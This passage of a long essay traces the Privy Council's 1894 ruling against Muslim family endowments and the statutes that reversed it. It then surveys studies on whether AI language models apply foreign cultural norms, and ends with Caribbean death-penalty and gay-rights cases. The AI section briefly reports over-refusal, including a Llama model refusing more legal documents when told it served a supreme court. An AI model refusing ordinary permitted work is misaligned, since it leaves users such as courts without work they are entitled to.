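On 21 December 1868 two landowners signed a deed that made all their land a waqf, with themselves as managers. The income was for their children and family "from generation to generation" and, if the family died out, for the poor, widows and orphans. The founders said they wanted to preserve the property and the family's name and prestige. They also barred the beneficiaries from demanding accounts. These facts are from the Calcutta High Court's 1891 decision in *Abul Fata Mahomed Ishak And Ors. vs Rasamaya Dhur Chowdhuri And Ors*.

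In 1874 the founders declared that they needed money and had revoked the deed. One of them, deep in debt, mortgaged and sold many parcels of the land. His sons sued in 1888, asking the court to remove him as manager and to take the land back from the people who had acquired it.

The trial court agreed with the sons, but the High Court reversed its decision. The two appeal judges accepted that a waqf could support the founder's family for a time if its main purpose was religious or charitable. They could not believe that Muslim law let owners shelter land from creditors forever and take back land they had sold at full price. That worry was reasonable, whatever the rule in Muslim law was, because the buyers had paid for the land.

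### The ruling of 1894

The sons appealed to London. *Creating a law of Muslim endowments* (2011) describes how five law lords considered the case on three days in November and December 1894. They heard no witnesses and never met the parties, who lived in the Sylhet district of north-eastern Bengal. They relied on the lower courts' records, the lawyers' arguments and their own knowledge of the law.

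Lord Hobhouse, who delivered the judgment in *Abul Fata v Russomoy*, said that Muslim law clearly ought to govern a purely Muslim arrangement. The court reasoned that Muslim law forbade an ordinary gift to a long succession of unborn descendants. The judges had asked the sons' lawyer how the same arrangement could become lawful just because the founder called it a waqf in the name of God or for the sake of the poor. They reported that he gave no answer, "nor can their Lordships see any". In their view, a waqf needed a substantial gift to charity at some point. The poor would get nothing here until the family died out, which might never happen, so the judges considered the gift to them illusory and said the founders had included them "merely to give it a colour of piety".

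However, a book that the judgment mentioned contained an answer. The *Hedaya*, a standard work of Muslim law that the Bengal government had published in English in 1791, reports the view that an endowment is incomplete unless its last beneficiaries can never die out. An ordinary gift could not last for ever, but a waqf had to, so founders named the poor last because there will always be poor people. The court had mistaken this legal formality for a disguise.

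The judges also had the opinion of Ameer Ali, who had dissented in *Bikani Mia* and defended family endowments at length. They quoted him repeatedly, then dismissed his texts as "of an abstract character" and his precedents as "very imperfectly stated". They said the Prophet's precepts might be excellent "in their proper application" and might, for all they knew, have shaped the law of waqf as Ameer Ali claimed. Whether the precepts had done so was nearly the whole question, but the judges ruled without settling it. Ameer Ali was later appointed to the court himself, too late to affect the ruling.

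### English ideas in a Muslim case

The result would have seemed natural to an English lawyer. Under the English rule against perpetuities, an owner can control property after death only for a limited time, traditionally the lifetime of people already living plus 21 years. Charitable trusts can last forever, but English law doesn't treat supporting one's own descendants as charity. An English judge who saw a permanent family trust would therefore look for a real gift to somebody outside the family, as the Privy Council did.

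Islamic Law Blog's *Abul Fata Mahomed Ishak v Russomoy Dhur Chowdury* (2016) finds an "uncanny similarity" between the ruling's principles and English inheritance law. Indian legislators had noticed the resemblance much earlier. Sachchidananda Sinha, a Hindu lawyer who supported Jinnah's bill in 1911, suggested that a conception of charity from an Elizabethan statute had influenced British judges, "perhaps unconsciously". The official explanation of a later statute, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 775 in The Mussalman Wakf Validating Act, 1930* (1930), went further, stating that the Privy Council had held such endowments illegal under the rule against perpetuities.

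That goes beyond the passages Sinha quoted, in which the court relied on Muslim law's own restriction on gifts. Nobody can prove what the judges were thinking, but Sinha's explanation accounts for why they found Ameer Ali's evidence so easy to dismiss, which ignorance alone does not. They had his texts, but if they took charity to mean helping strangers, a text that praised supporting one's family would have looked like good advice about life, with little bearing on the law of endowments. More texts would probably not have helped.

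### The House of Lords, 29 June 1896

Lord Stanley of Alderley raised the ruling in the House of Lords, in an exchange recorded in full in Hansard, the official record of debates. He reminded the government that Queen Victoria had guaranteed Indian Muslims the enjoyment of their own law. He said the judges had quoted good authorities "only for the purpose of disregarding them". He had heard of family endowments in Constantinople before the Indian cases arose. He also thought the principle should be familiar to Christians, and quoted St Paul's warning that anyone who fails to provide for his own household "is worse than an infidel".

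Stanley asked about petitions against the ruling. The Earl of Onslow replied for the government that the court had decided the case "strictly in accordance with the Mussulman law". He said that his office knew of no petitions and was "quite certain that they were not numerous".

Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, instead objected to anyone arguing with the judgment at all, though he had not sat on the case. He said that a decision of the highest court of appeal "becomes the law of the land". In his view, Stanley could propose a change in the law, but otherwise should read the judgment. He added, to laughter and cheers, that Stanley should also understand it.

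A scholar could check Onslow's claim against the texts and the practice of Muslim countries. Halsbury held that whatever the court said about Muslim law was the law in British India, which left nothing to check. Most legal systems have a similar rule, and it is a workable way to end lawsuits. But it cannot support the competence defence, since a court that is right by definition can't show that it understands anybody's norms. Stanley answered that if the Privy Council's decisions made the law, it was fair to ask the government to alter it.

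### Nineteen years to an Act

Jinnah introduced a bill to do so on 17 March 1911. He told the council that people had "hunted down" old endowments all over India and that courts had declared them invalid. People who wanted to create new endowments could not tell what would satisfy the courts. One judge might accept a sixth of the income as a substantial gift to charity while another insisted on half, and judges might also differ on whether the poor could be made to wait one lifetime or two.

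By then some British lawyers had also turned against the ruling. W. C. Petheram, a former chief justice of Bengal, wrote in 1897 that every Muslim who had discussed the subject with him agreed with Ameer Ali. He had also looked at books on how judges in Muslim countries applied the law. Roland Wilson, who wrote a digest of the Muslim law used in India, thought that Ameer Ali had proved his case on the law "up to the hilt", but he treated whether family endowments were good public policy as a separate question.

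Wilson distinguishes the complaint that a court misreported a community's norm from the complaint that it decided the norm was bad. The worry about creditors was of the second kind, and Jinnah took it seriously. His draft required founders to put endowments in writing and register them, so that lenders could find out what a borrower really owned. The Privy Council had one family's deed before it and could only uphold the endowment or strike it down.

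The correction took so long because both the government and Muslims had been hesitant about legislation. Jinnah needed the Viceroy's permission even to introduce the bill, and the government had said a year earlier that it was not prepared to legislate merely to upset judicial decisions. The official who answered him in 1911 promised only "benevolent neutrality". He said that most Muslims had opposed legislation when the government last considered it, partly because they hoped to persuade the Privy Council to change its mind and partly because they disliked the idea of a legislature touching religious law. Lawyers brought test cases, which failed. One Muslim member who supported the bill asked that nobody treat it as a precedent for interfering with the rest of Muslim law.

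The bill became law on 7 March 1913. Its preamble says tactfully that "doubts have arisen" about family endowments (Indian Kanoon, *The Mussalman Wakf Validating Act, 1913*, 1913). Section 3 lets a Muslim create one if the ultimate benefit goes to the poor or to another lasting religious or charitable purpose. Under the Act, a deed like the one in *Abul Fata* would be valid.

Courts then held that the Act did not cover endowments made before it. A 1930 Act extended it to them but protected rights that other people had already acquired, so families whose land had gone to buyers could not count on getting it back. The correction had taken 36 years for older endowments, and from Ameer Ali's point of view it was still incomplete. The Allahabad High Court (1968) rejected an argument that the 1913 Act had made support for the family a sufficient charitable purpose on its own. The founder still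 had to leave something eventually to the poor or to another recognised purpose.

### The precedent goes to East Africa

In October 1951 the court decided *Fatuma Binti Mohammed Bin Salim Bakhshuwen and another v Mohammed Bin Salim* (1951), an appeal from East Africa about another family endowment. India had abandoned the *Abul Fata* rule by statute 38 years earlier, but the statute did not apply in Kenya, and the court followed its old precedent.

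The people defending the endowment had relied on the Koran and on commentators who wrote for the whole Muslim world. The judges used this against them, reasoning that if Muslim law was the same everywhere, what the court had said about it in an Indian case also applied in East Africa. They saw no relevant difference between the Hanafi school of law, which the court had applied in the Indian cases, and the Shafi'i school, which most Muslims followed on the East African coast, though the lawyers had not explained the differences properly. The judges also declined to reopen the 1894 ruling.

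Norman Anderson, an English scholar of Islamic law, pointed out in 1959 that this reasoning failed because the classical texts shared by Muslims everywhere supported the endowment. British judges had created the rule from India, which is why lawyers called the mixture "Anglo-Muhammadan law". The court had applied a local distortion abroad as though it were universal. Anyone who uses an AI model on people unlike those it learned from risks the same error.

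In an early case, a colonial judge in Kenya named Hamilton wrote that Muslim law itself allowed endowments purely for a family's benefit, and that the Privy Council had gradually changed this in India. The Privy Council criticised his remarks decades later, in 1951.

East Africa needed legislation as well, and Kenya passed an ordinance on endowments in 1951. Kenya's Waqf Act of 2022 still provides that an endowment is not invalid merely because the poor must wait to benefit until the founder's family has died out.

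### How far one case goes

Anderson believed that British judges had built up an impressive record of applying religious and customary laws from cultures very different from their own with sympathy and intelligence. He made an exception for the law of waqf, where he thought Muslims had suffered more than in any other branch of law from alien ideas, from misreading or ignorance of Islamic doctrine, and from rigidity.

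*Abul Fata* therefore cannot be treated as typical of the court's work. It is famous because it went wrong, and a ruling that gets local law right rarely provokes petitions or an Act of Parliament. Even on endowments, the court's record is mixed. Abbasi, in *The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council and Islamic Endowments (Awqāf)*, surveys judgments from 1840 to 1968 and credits the court with significant developments in the law, but calls its decision on family endowments controversial. One of these developments, according to Islamic Law Blog's *The Long Shadow of England’s Privy Council Cast on the Islamic Law* (2016), allowed endowments to hold company shares and government securities as well as land. To estimate how often the court misread local norms, researchers would have to draw a fair sample of its rulings and ask specialists in each body of law to assess them, and the specialists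 would sometimes disagree.

The case also doesn't show that distance caused the mistake. The Calcutta judges lived among Muslims and ruled the same way three years before London did. Hamilton, a colonial judge, understood the law better than either court. In the 1950s a judge on East Africa's own appeal court interpreted "any person", in a statute meant to repair the damage, as "any living person". Anderson considered this another refusal to look at Muslim law. But distance did affect correction. After talking to Muslims in India, Petheram published his doubts within three years of the ruling, while the court in London was still following it in 1951.

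A foreign norm can also produce a result that some local people prefer. During the debate on Jinnah's bill, Bhupendranath Basu gave an example of the court's errors in Hindu law. Hindu lawyers had held that a childless widow who inherited her husband's property lost it if she later became "unchaste". The Privy Council let her keep it, applying what Basu called an English principle that nobody can take back property once it has passed to an heir. He thought the result absurd, because a widow who remarried still forfeited everything. Basu may have been right about Hindu law, but he did not report widows' views of the ruling.

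## Whether AI systems carry foreign norms into their decisions

The judges who decided *Abul Fata* had good authorities on Muslim law in front of them but still seem to have interpreted them according to an English idea of charity. A language model's training data may well include the same authorities, so a list of its training texts wouldn't show whose norms it applies, and researchers have to test what it does. Most have used questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. Fewer have asked models to make decisions and compared the results across countries.

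### Measuring a gap in values

The usual questionnaire is the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, politics, work and family in many countries since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ten of the survey's questions are also used to draw a "cultural map" of the world. Their topics include trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and a say in public life.

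Researchers can also measure distance one question at a time, without the map, as Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) did in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. For questions with ordered answers, they counted the steps between the model's answer and each person's, took the average, and divided it by the largest possible number of steps.

Suppose a survey asks whether adults have a duty to support a cousin who has no work. The model answers "disagree". After the researchers name the country in the prompt, it answers "agree". These numbers are invented:

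| Answer | Share of people | Steps from "disagree" | Steps from "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Agree | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Disagree | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Strongly disagree | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| Average steps | | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Distance (average divided by 3) | | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Naming the country closes half of the gap. The remaining distance of 0.20 is the lowest any single answer can reach here, since "strongly agree" would score 0.27. It exists because people in the country disagree with each other, so no change to the model could remove it. Gaps measured this way therefore overstate how foreign a model is and understate how well remedies work.

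Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, and compared the answers with those of people in thirteen countries. With English prompts that named no country, the average distances between the models' answers and people's answers were between 0.31 and 0.37. These distances can't replace the invented 80% for norms in the earlier comparison between a model and a panel of residents, because they are not error rates.

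### American answers from Chinese models

The first large comparisons date from 2023. Durmus and colleagues, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), asked models questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research polls. By default, the models' answers came closest to opinion in the United States and parts of Western Europe, as Wang and Suresh note in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026). Atari and colleagues found the same year as Durmus that OpenAI's GPT models answered most like people in countries culturally close to the United States. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024), placed five GPT models on a map of countries' cultural values, and all five were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

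Most of this early evidence came from American models, so the obvious explanation was that companies export the values of their home country. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* by giving ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable. They compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries.

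The Chinese models also answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers scored similarity on the World Values Survey questions, where 1 means an identical pattern of answers and 0 means no relation. The models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. Like the Americans, the models were more willing than the Chinese respondents to justify homosexuality and casual sex, and less willing to justify corporal punishment.

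China's government requires models to express socialist values, so Chinese companies probably didn't intend this. Haslett and colleagues suspect the causes are English-language training data and training on the output of American models, but the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check.

A model's origin may matter more than this. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites work by Buyl and colleagues in which 19 models differed in ideology by region of origin. The two findings are compatible, because Chinese and American models can differ from each other and still both be closer to American opinion.

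National averages also hide much of the disagreement within a country. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model that matched the Chinese average would still give different answers from many people in China.

### Whether the questionnaires can be trusted

A person who thinks abortion is never justifiable will probably still think so if a survey lists the answers in a different order, but models are less consistent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

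They also re-examined a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model ranked the countries when they made it choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. They accept that models may be stable in narrower settings, and they don't conclude that such tests are worthless. But a result from one format is weak evidence about what the model will do in another.

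In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the ten questions behind the cultural map to twelve models, including Chinese models, a French one and one built for Arabic speakers. They varied the wording and tone of the instructions and repeated identical prompts to see how much the answers moved by chance. For 42 per cent of the pairs of model and question, this noise was larger than the differences between models. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one about homosexuality under 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions.

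Even so, all ten models they could place on the map landed in its self-expression half. They couldn't place the other two because a Llama model refused to rate homosexuality or abortion and the Arabic model refused to answer about national pride. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found steadier behaviour than Khan and colleagues did, with seven of eight prompt wordings usually producing the same response.

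The measurements are too rough to show whether a model is closer to Sweden or to Canada, but they may be good enough to show that it is far from Jordan. Even that is uncertain, because Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, and a flaw in the questionnaire that pushed every model the same way would also make the models agree. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the shared lean comes at least as much from the questionnaire as from the training data.

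### From answers to decisions

A housing authority needs to know how a model will treat the cousin, and survey answers on questions such as whether God is important are a poor guide to that. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in 3,000 realistic dilemmas. The average correlation was 0.32, so stated values accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in choices. For 47 human participants it was 0.41, so the questionnaire didn't predict people's choices well either.

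The ten models' choices correlated almost perfectly with each other, so an authority that changed supplier to avoid a foreign norm might end up with a model that follows the same norm. In the St. Louis housing experiment, however, one model behaved very differently from the other seven.

None of this directly tests whether differences between a model's survey answers and a country's predict differences in their decisions. That would require people from several countries to both answer the survey and decide the cases. The next best evidence comes from experiments that measure what models choose or recommend, without using the survey.

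*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas on subjects such as family, work and education. Each came with ten unlabelled answers, each in the style of a different group of cultures, so random choice would select each style 10 per cent of the time. The models chose the Nordic answer 20.2 per cent of the time, the Middle Eastern and North African one 5.8 per cent and the Eastern European one 5.6 per cent. They chose the sub-Saharan African answer slightly more often than the Anglo one, at 11.5 against 11.3 per cent, which a simple preference for the West wouldn't explain. An OpenAI model had written the answers in English from descriptions of each culture, so the models may partly have been choosing the best-written answers. A comparison with chance also doesn't show what people from those cultures would have picked.

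Wang and Suresh asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions about legal and official matters, such as unemployment insurance, without saying which country they meant. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules for 74.5 per cent of the English questions and Chinese rules for 53.3 per cent of the Chinese ones. Even the Chinese models assumed American rules for 81 per cent of the English questions. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or answered in general terms.

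This is partly a factual mistake, but foreign rules also carry foreign norms. If a model applied the American federal definition of a dependent to our applicant without saying so, it would count neither her grandmother nor her cousin. Jamaicans and Kenyans who write in English could be especially exposed, though the experiment didn't include questions from either country.

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) described a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy. They asked GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to recommend a therapist. GPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States lowered DeepSeek's average by another 13 points but didn't significantly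 change GPT-4o's.

The experiment used only one description of one friend and had no human respondents for comparison, so its evidence is weak. Still, it raises a possible problem for anyone who wants models to follow local norms. If stigma keeps people from getting help, a model that adapts to that stigma may fit the culture but harm the patient.

**Judging speech.** Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked 175 disabled people in the United States and India to rate social media comments for prejudice against disabled people, from 0 to 10. Eight models rated the same comments. For the prejudiced ones, the averages were:

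| Who rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Four American models | 8.6 |
| Disabled people in India | 7.0 |
| Disabled people in the United States | 6.5 |
| Four Indian models | 6.1 |

The American models' judgments were closer to the Indians' than to the Americans', although models that simply reproduced American norms should have agreed best with Americans. The models' severity may come more from their developers' caution than from any national view.

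The explanations differed more clearly along cultural lines. Indian participants paid attention to what the speaker intended and often wanted to educate them, while the models relied on Western ideas about prejudice that rarely appeared in the Indians' explanations. A model could therefore match a community's scores while giving different reasons. All eight models were also more lenient towards the same comments when they were in Hindi, which would leave Hindi speakers with less protection. Three of the four Indian models were adaptations of Meta's Llama, so the Indian and American models were not fully separate groups.

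### Asking in the local language

The simplest remedy is to use the community's own language, which a local authority would often do anyway. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this and three ways of naming the country in the prompt. The table gives the share of the original gap that each prompt closed, calculated from their averages. A negative figure means the answers moved away from local opinion.

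| Model | Local language, no country | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Changing the language alone made almost no difference for three of the models and made the fourth worse. Haslett and colleagues found a small benefit from matching the language to the respondents' nationality, which raised the similarity score by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey questions, where the Americans' lead was about 0.30.

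Changing the language changes models' answers, as the health experiment showed, but it doesn't reliably bring them closer to local norms. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on moral judgements in several languages. The verdicts varied with the language, but the models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when those judgements were Chinese.

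The language of a prompt can also shift different models' advice in opposite directions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, collected advice from three models on dilemmas such as arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Every prompt named the user's country. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice was 0.14 points more individualist in the local language, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

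The study's main claim, that all three models are too individualist for most of these countries, is less secure because the survey questions don't seem to match the topics the study assigns to them. For instance, the study uses one question to measure attitudes to women's careers, but Wedgwood and colleagues' inventory lists it as a question about trust in institutions.

### Naming the country

Naming the country worked better, and for three of the four models it worked best when the prompt asked how someone from that country would answer. A fifth of the gap is more than it may sound, because each model gave a single answer to questions that divide every population and so could never have closed the whole gap. Models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers did no better on this prompt than GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

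The gains came mostly from questions about religion, gender roles and work, where countries differ in well-known ways. They were consistently large for Jordan, Egypt, India and China and small for Britain, Canada and the United States. On trust in institutions, GPT-5.4 overestimated the trust that Indians report and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

A model with a rough, stereotyped picture of each country would produce this pattern, scoring well wherever the picture is right. Durmus and colleagues had already found that naming a country could lead a model to give stereotyped justifications. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different failure, in which models asked to represent various countries gave similar answers for all of them, close to the middle of the scale.

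Stereotypes could harm our applicant even if they were accurate on average. A model told that families in her country look after their old people might infer that her grandmother has other relatives to go to. Nothing in her file indicates this, and the official reading the ranking wouldn't see the inference.

The most successful prompt also has the model predict what somebody else would say, rather than make a decision. An authority could tell the model to rank households by that prediction, but Wedgwood and colleagues tested only the prediction. What a typical resident would say may differ from the law, or from what a panel would decide after hearing the applicant.

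### Supplying local rules

A housing authority would most naturally give the model the authority's own rules, but this remedy has the least evidence behind it. The closest test is by Khan and colleagues, who tried to make models answer like people from 15 countries. When the prompt described the person to imitate, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.1 times the gap between people in different countries. Using software to build a better prompt from example survey questions and real human answers reduced this to 1.9 times.

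Local examples evidently help a great deal. But at 1.9, a person from another country was still, on average, a better guide to a population's opinions than a model trying to imitate that population. Also, the examples were survey answers, whereas an authority would supply definitions, guidance and past decisions.

Rules may work better than examples, because a written definition of "dependant" is far more specific than "answer as if you are from Kenya". But a model given the definition might still apply a foreign norm to a case it doesn't cover, such as the cousin who minds the child. None of these studies tested this, which would require giving a model a community's rules and then cases that the rules don't settle.

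### Rankings and verdicts

There is less evidence on how models decide who gets scarce help, the task in the housing example. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared how models and people share goods that cannot be divided. The models preferred stricter standards of fairness than people did but also acted more selfishly, and further training on existing data did little to bring them closer to people. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that in medical decisions, models stressed the patient's own choice when the patient decided, the patient's welfare when a clinician did, and fairness to everyone when a committee did.

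These results show that models can disagree with people and can apply different principles when the framing changes. To show that the models' norms are foreign, a study would also have to find that the models agree more with people elsewhere.

The cultural values a model favours in hiring can also depend on the prompt. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and loyalty to a group. The models' preferences shifted when the researchers asked them to give reasons before choosing, or described the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. A company would have to fix the exact prompt before it could say which culture such a model favours, and it would still need to compare the model's choices with those of local employers.

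*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports a more basic obstacle for courts, a model's refusal to do the work. Telling a small Llama model that it was working for a supreme court raised its refusals from 3 to 16 of 30 real legal documents in English, but only from 2 to 3 in French and from 3 to 4 in German. A court with several official languages would therefore get more refusals in some languages than in others, whatever norms the model's verdicts carried.

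The evidence that foreign norms reach users is strongest for advice and information, where the language of a question can change which country's rules a model assumes or how strongly it recommends a therapist. When judging speech, models differ from local people, but their scores don't follow national lines. These studies don't compare models with local decision-makers in ranking households, sentencing offenders or deciding who should raise a child.

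A housing authority could test a model for foreign norms itself by having two panels of residents separately decide the same 200 closed files, then giving the model those files and the local rules. If the panels differed from each other on 30 files and the model's decisions differed from each panel's on about 35, its norms would hardly be foreign in practice. If the model's decisions differed on 70, and most of the extra files involved cousins, the authority would know to write a rule about cousins next.

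## Whether distance protects minorities and unpopular people

Comparing a model's decisions with those of two panels of residents would show whether the model follows local norms, including unjust ones. If both panels put gay couples at the bottom of the housing list, a model that ranked them higher would fail the test, even though many people would consider its ranking fairer.

The best argument for an outsider is that distance can protect unpopular people. Those who badly need a court's protection often have few friends nearby. A politician gains no votes by helping a convicted murderer, and a local judge, unlike a judge in London, has to live among people who may want the murderer hanged. The argument works even if the outsider is no wiser than the local judge, because it only requires the outsider to be freer from local pressure.

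A distant judge may be free to protect an unpopular group but not want to. Distance removes one reason for siding with the majority without adding a reason to side with anyone else, so the argument that it protects minorities depends on how distant judges have ruled.

### The "Persons" case

In 1927 five women from Alberta petitioned for a ruling on whether women could sit in Canada's Senate. The constitution of 1867 let the government appoint "qualified persons", and Canada's Supreme Court held in 1928 that this meant men, because lawmakers in 1867 would have understood it that way. The Privy Council reversed the decision in 1929. Lord Sankey called the exclusion of women from public office "a relic of days more barbarous than ours" and compared the constitution to "a living tree".

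The distant court helped people the national court had ruled against, but distance may not have been the reason. The judges in London were not defying a hostile majority, since most Canadian women had been able to vote in federal elections for about a decade and the government itself had referred the question to the courts. The judges were also not simply applying British practice, because women could not sit in the House of Lords until 1958.

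### Fourteen years under sentence of death

Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan had far less public sympathy. In 1979, a Jamaican court sentenced them to death for murder. Three times, officials read them a death warrant and moved them to cells beside the gallows. They were still waiting in November 1993, when seven Privy Council judges unanimously ruled that hanging them after so long would be inhuman. The judges added that a delay of more than five years after sentence would normally be too long, and abandoned the Council's contrary ruling from 1982.

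*Pratt and Morgan* spared well over a hundred prisoners around the Caribbean. Lord Griffiths wrote of an "instinctive revulsion" against hanging a man after many years of waiting, and attributed it to "our humanity". Many Caribbean people did not share this revulsion, and since Britain had stopped hanging murderers in the 1960s, they could reasonably see the ruling as a foreign norm.

Governments objected that the five-year limit was hard to meet because prisoners could also petition international human rights bodies, which were slow. In 1997 Jamaica withdrew from the treaty that let its prisoners petition the UN Human Rights Committee. Trinidad and Tobago announced its withdrawal from the American Convention on Human Rights in 1998 and hanged ten men in 1999. In 2002 Barbados amended its constitution so that delay could no longer make an execution unlawful. The ruling saved the prisoners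 who had already waited for years, but the governments' reaction left later prisoners with fewer places to appeal.

The Caribbean Court of Justice took shape during this dispute, and its critics feared that governments wanted a "hanging court".

### Laws that the bill of rights could not touch

At independence, several Caribbean constitutions included a bill of rights and a savings clause that shielded older laws from it. Roe and O'Kola, writing in Counsel, quote the clause in Barbados, under which no law made before 30 November 1966 could be held "inconsistent with" the guaranteed rights. Jamaica's clause covered punishments that had been lawful before independence. In *Pratt and Morgan* the judges avoided the clause by reasoning that it protected hanging, but not hanging after a fourteen-year wait.

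The automatic death sentence for murder was harder to challenge. In 2004 nine judges heard appeals from Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago, and Jamaica together. The court accepted that an automatic death sentence was inhuman punishment, but in *Boyce*, from Barbados, and in *Matthew*, five of the nine judges held that the savings clauses protected it.

The Jamaican prisoner, Lambert Watson, won. Roe and O'Kola group his case with the other two, but Jamaica had rewritten its murder law in 1992, so the court held that the new version was not protected as an old law. A colonial law was therefore safe from challenge only until a parliament modernised it.

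Raznovich disputes that the texts required the majority's reading. In an earlier article in Counsel, he cites Lord Millett's memoirs as evidence that the choice of panel had settled the result before the hearing. Millett had dissented in *Roodal* but did not sit on the 2004 appeals. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in 2007 that Barbados's automatic sentence breached the American Convention.

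### The court that was supposed to hang people

Barbados moved its appeals to the Caribbean Court of Justice in 2005. In June 2018, in *Nervais*, that court struck down the automatic death sentence that the Privy Council in London had upheld in *Boyce*.

The two courts disagreed about which of two provisions to apply first. At independence, Barbados required its courts to read older laws with whatever changes would make them fit the new constitution. In *Boyce*, the majority in London first applied the savings clause, which made the old law consistent with the bill of rights by definition, so there was nothing to change. The Caribbean judges first applied the duty to adapt old laws, which let them make the death sentence optional. They also objected that the majority's reading would deprive people of their rights "in perpetuity", as Raznovich notes in Counsel. Roe and O'Kola suggest that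 the Caribbean judges were reasoning from the result they wanted, but accept that the court was entitled to its view.

*Nervais* is a serious problem for the argument from distance, because judges from the region gave convicted murderers more protection than judges in London had. But the regional judges faced less pressure than this might suggest, because Barbados had not hanged anyone since 1984, its government had already promised to end the automatic death sentence, and the ruling left judges free to impose death in individual cases. The court is also somewhat removed from Barbadian politics, since it sits in Trinidad and a regional commission appoints its judges. Some distance may help, but a court doesn't have to be as far away as London.

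In 2022 a Trinidadian prisoner, Jay Chandler, asked the Privy Council to follow the Caribbean court. All nine judges refused. Raznovich emphasises that they accepted there were "tenable arguments" on both sides and relied on precedent. Roe and O'Kola reply that the judges were also not persuaded that *Matthew* was wrong. They add that Trinidad and Tobago's savings clause is not a colonial relic, because the country deliberately included it in its 1976 constitution, long after independence.

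### Marriage and gay sex

In 2022 the Privy Council rejected claims to same-sex marriage from two British territories, and neither ruling depended on a savings clause. In the Bermuda case, it restored a ban that Bermuda's own judges had struck down. In the Cayman Islands, Chantelle Day and Vickie Bodden Bush had won the right to marry from the chief justice in 2019, then lost it in the local appeal court. The Privy Council agreed with the appeal court. It held that the islands' constitution, which guarantees a right to marry "a person of the opposite sex", left same-sex marriage to the legislature.

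Distance may have made the judges more cautious. Unlike a Bermudian judge, a British judge who overrules a small territory on marriage risks looking like a colonial governor. Raznovich is harsher, claiming that some British judges began to "please the Caribbean establishment" once the region had set up a rival court. Roe and O'Kola respond with cases that governments lost, such as the Privy Council's 2023 ruling that the Bahamian constitution gives citizenship to the children of unmarried Bahamian fathers.

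The Caribbean Court of Justice was bolder in *McEwan* (2018). Police in Guyana had arrested four transgender people under an 1893 law against men wearing women's clothes in public for an "improper purpose". The court struck the law down and held that the savings clause did not protect it.

This record led the website 76 Crimes to predict that Trinidad and Tobago's ban on gay sex would be more likely to fall if the country joined the Caribbean court. Across the twelve independent English-speaking Caribbean states, however, the final court makes less difference than *McEwan* suggests:

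| Final court | Ban on gay sex ended | Ban still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Court of Justice | Belize (2016), Barbados (2022), Dominica (2024), Saint Lucia (2025) | Guyana |
| Privy Council | Bahamas (1991), Antigua and Barbuda (2022), St Kitts and Nevis (2022), Trinidad and Tobago (2026) | Grenada, Jamaica, St Vincent and the Grenadines |

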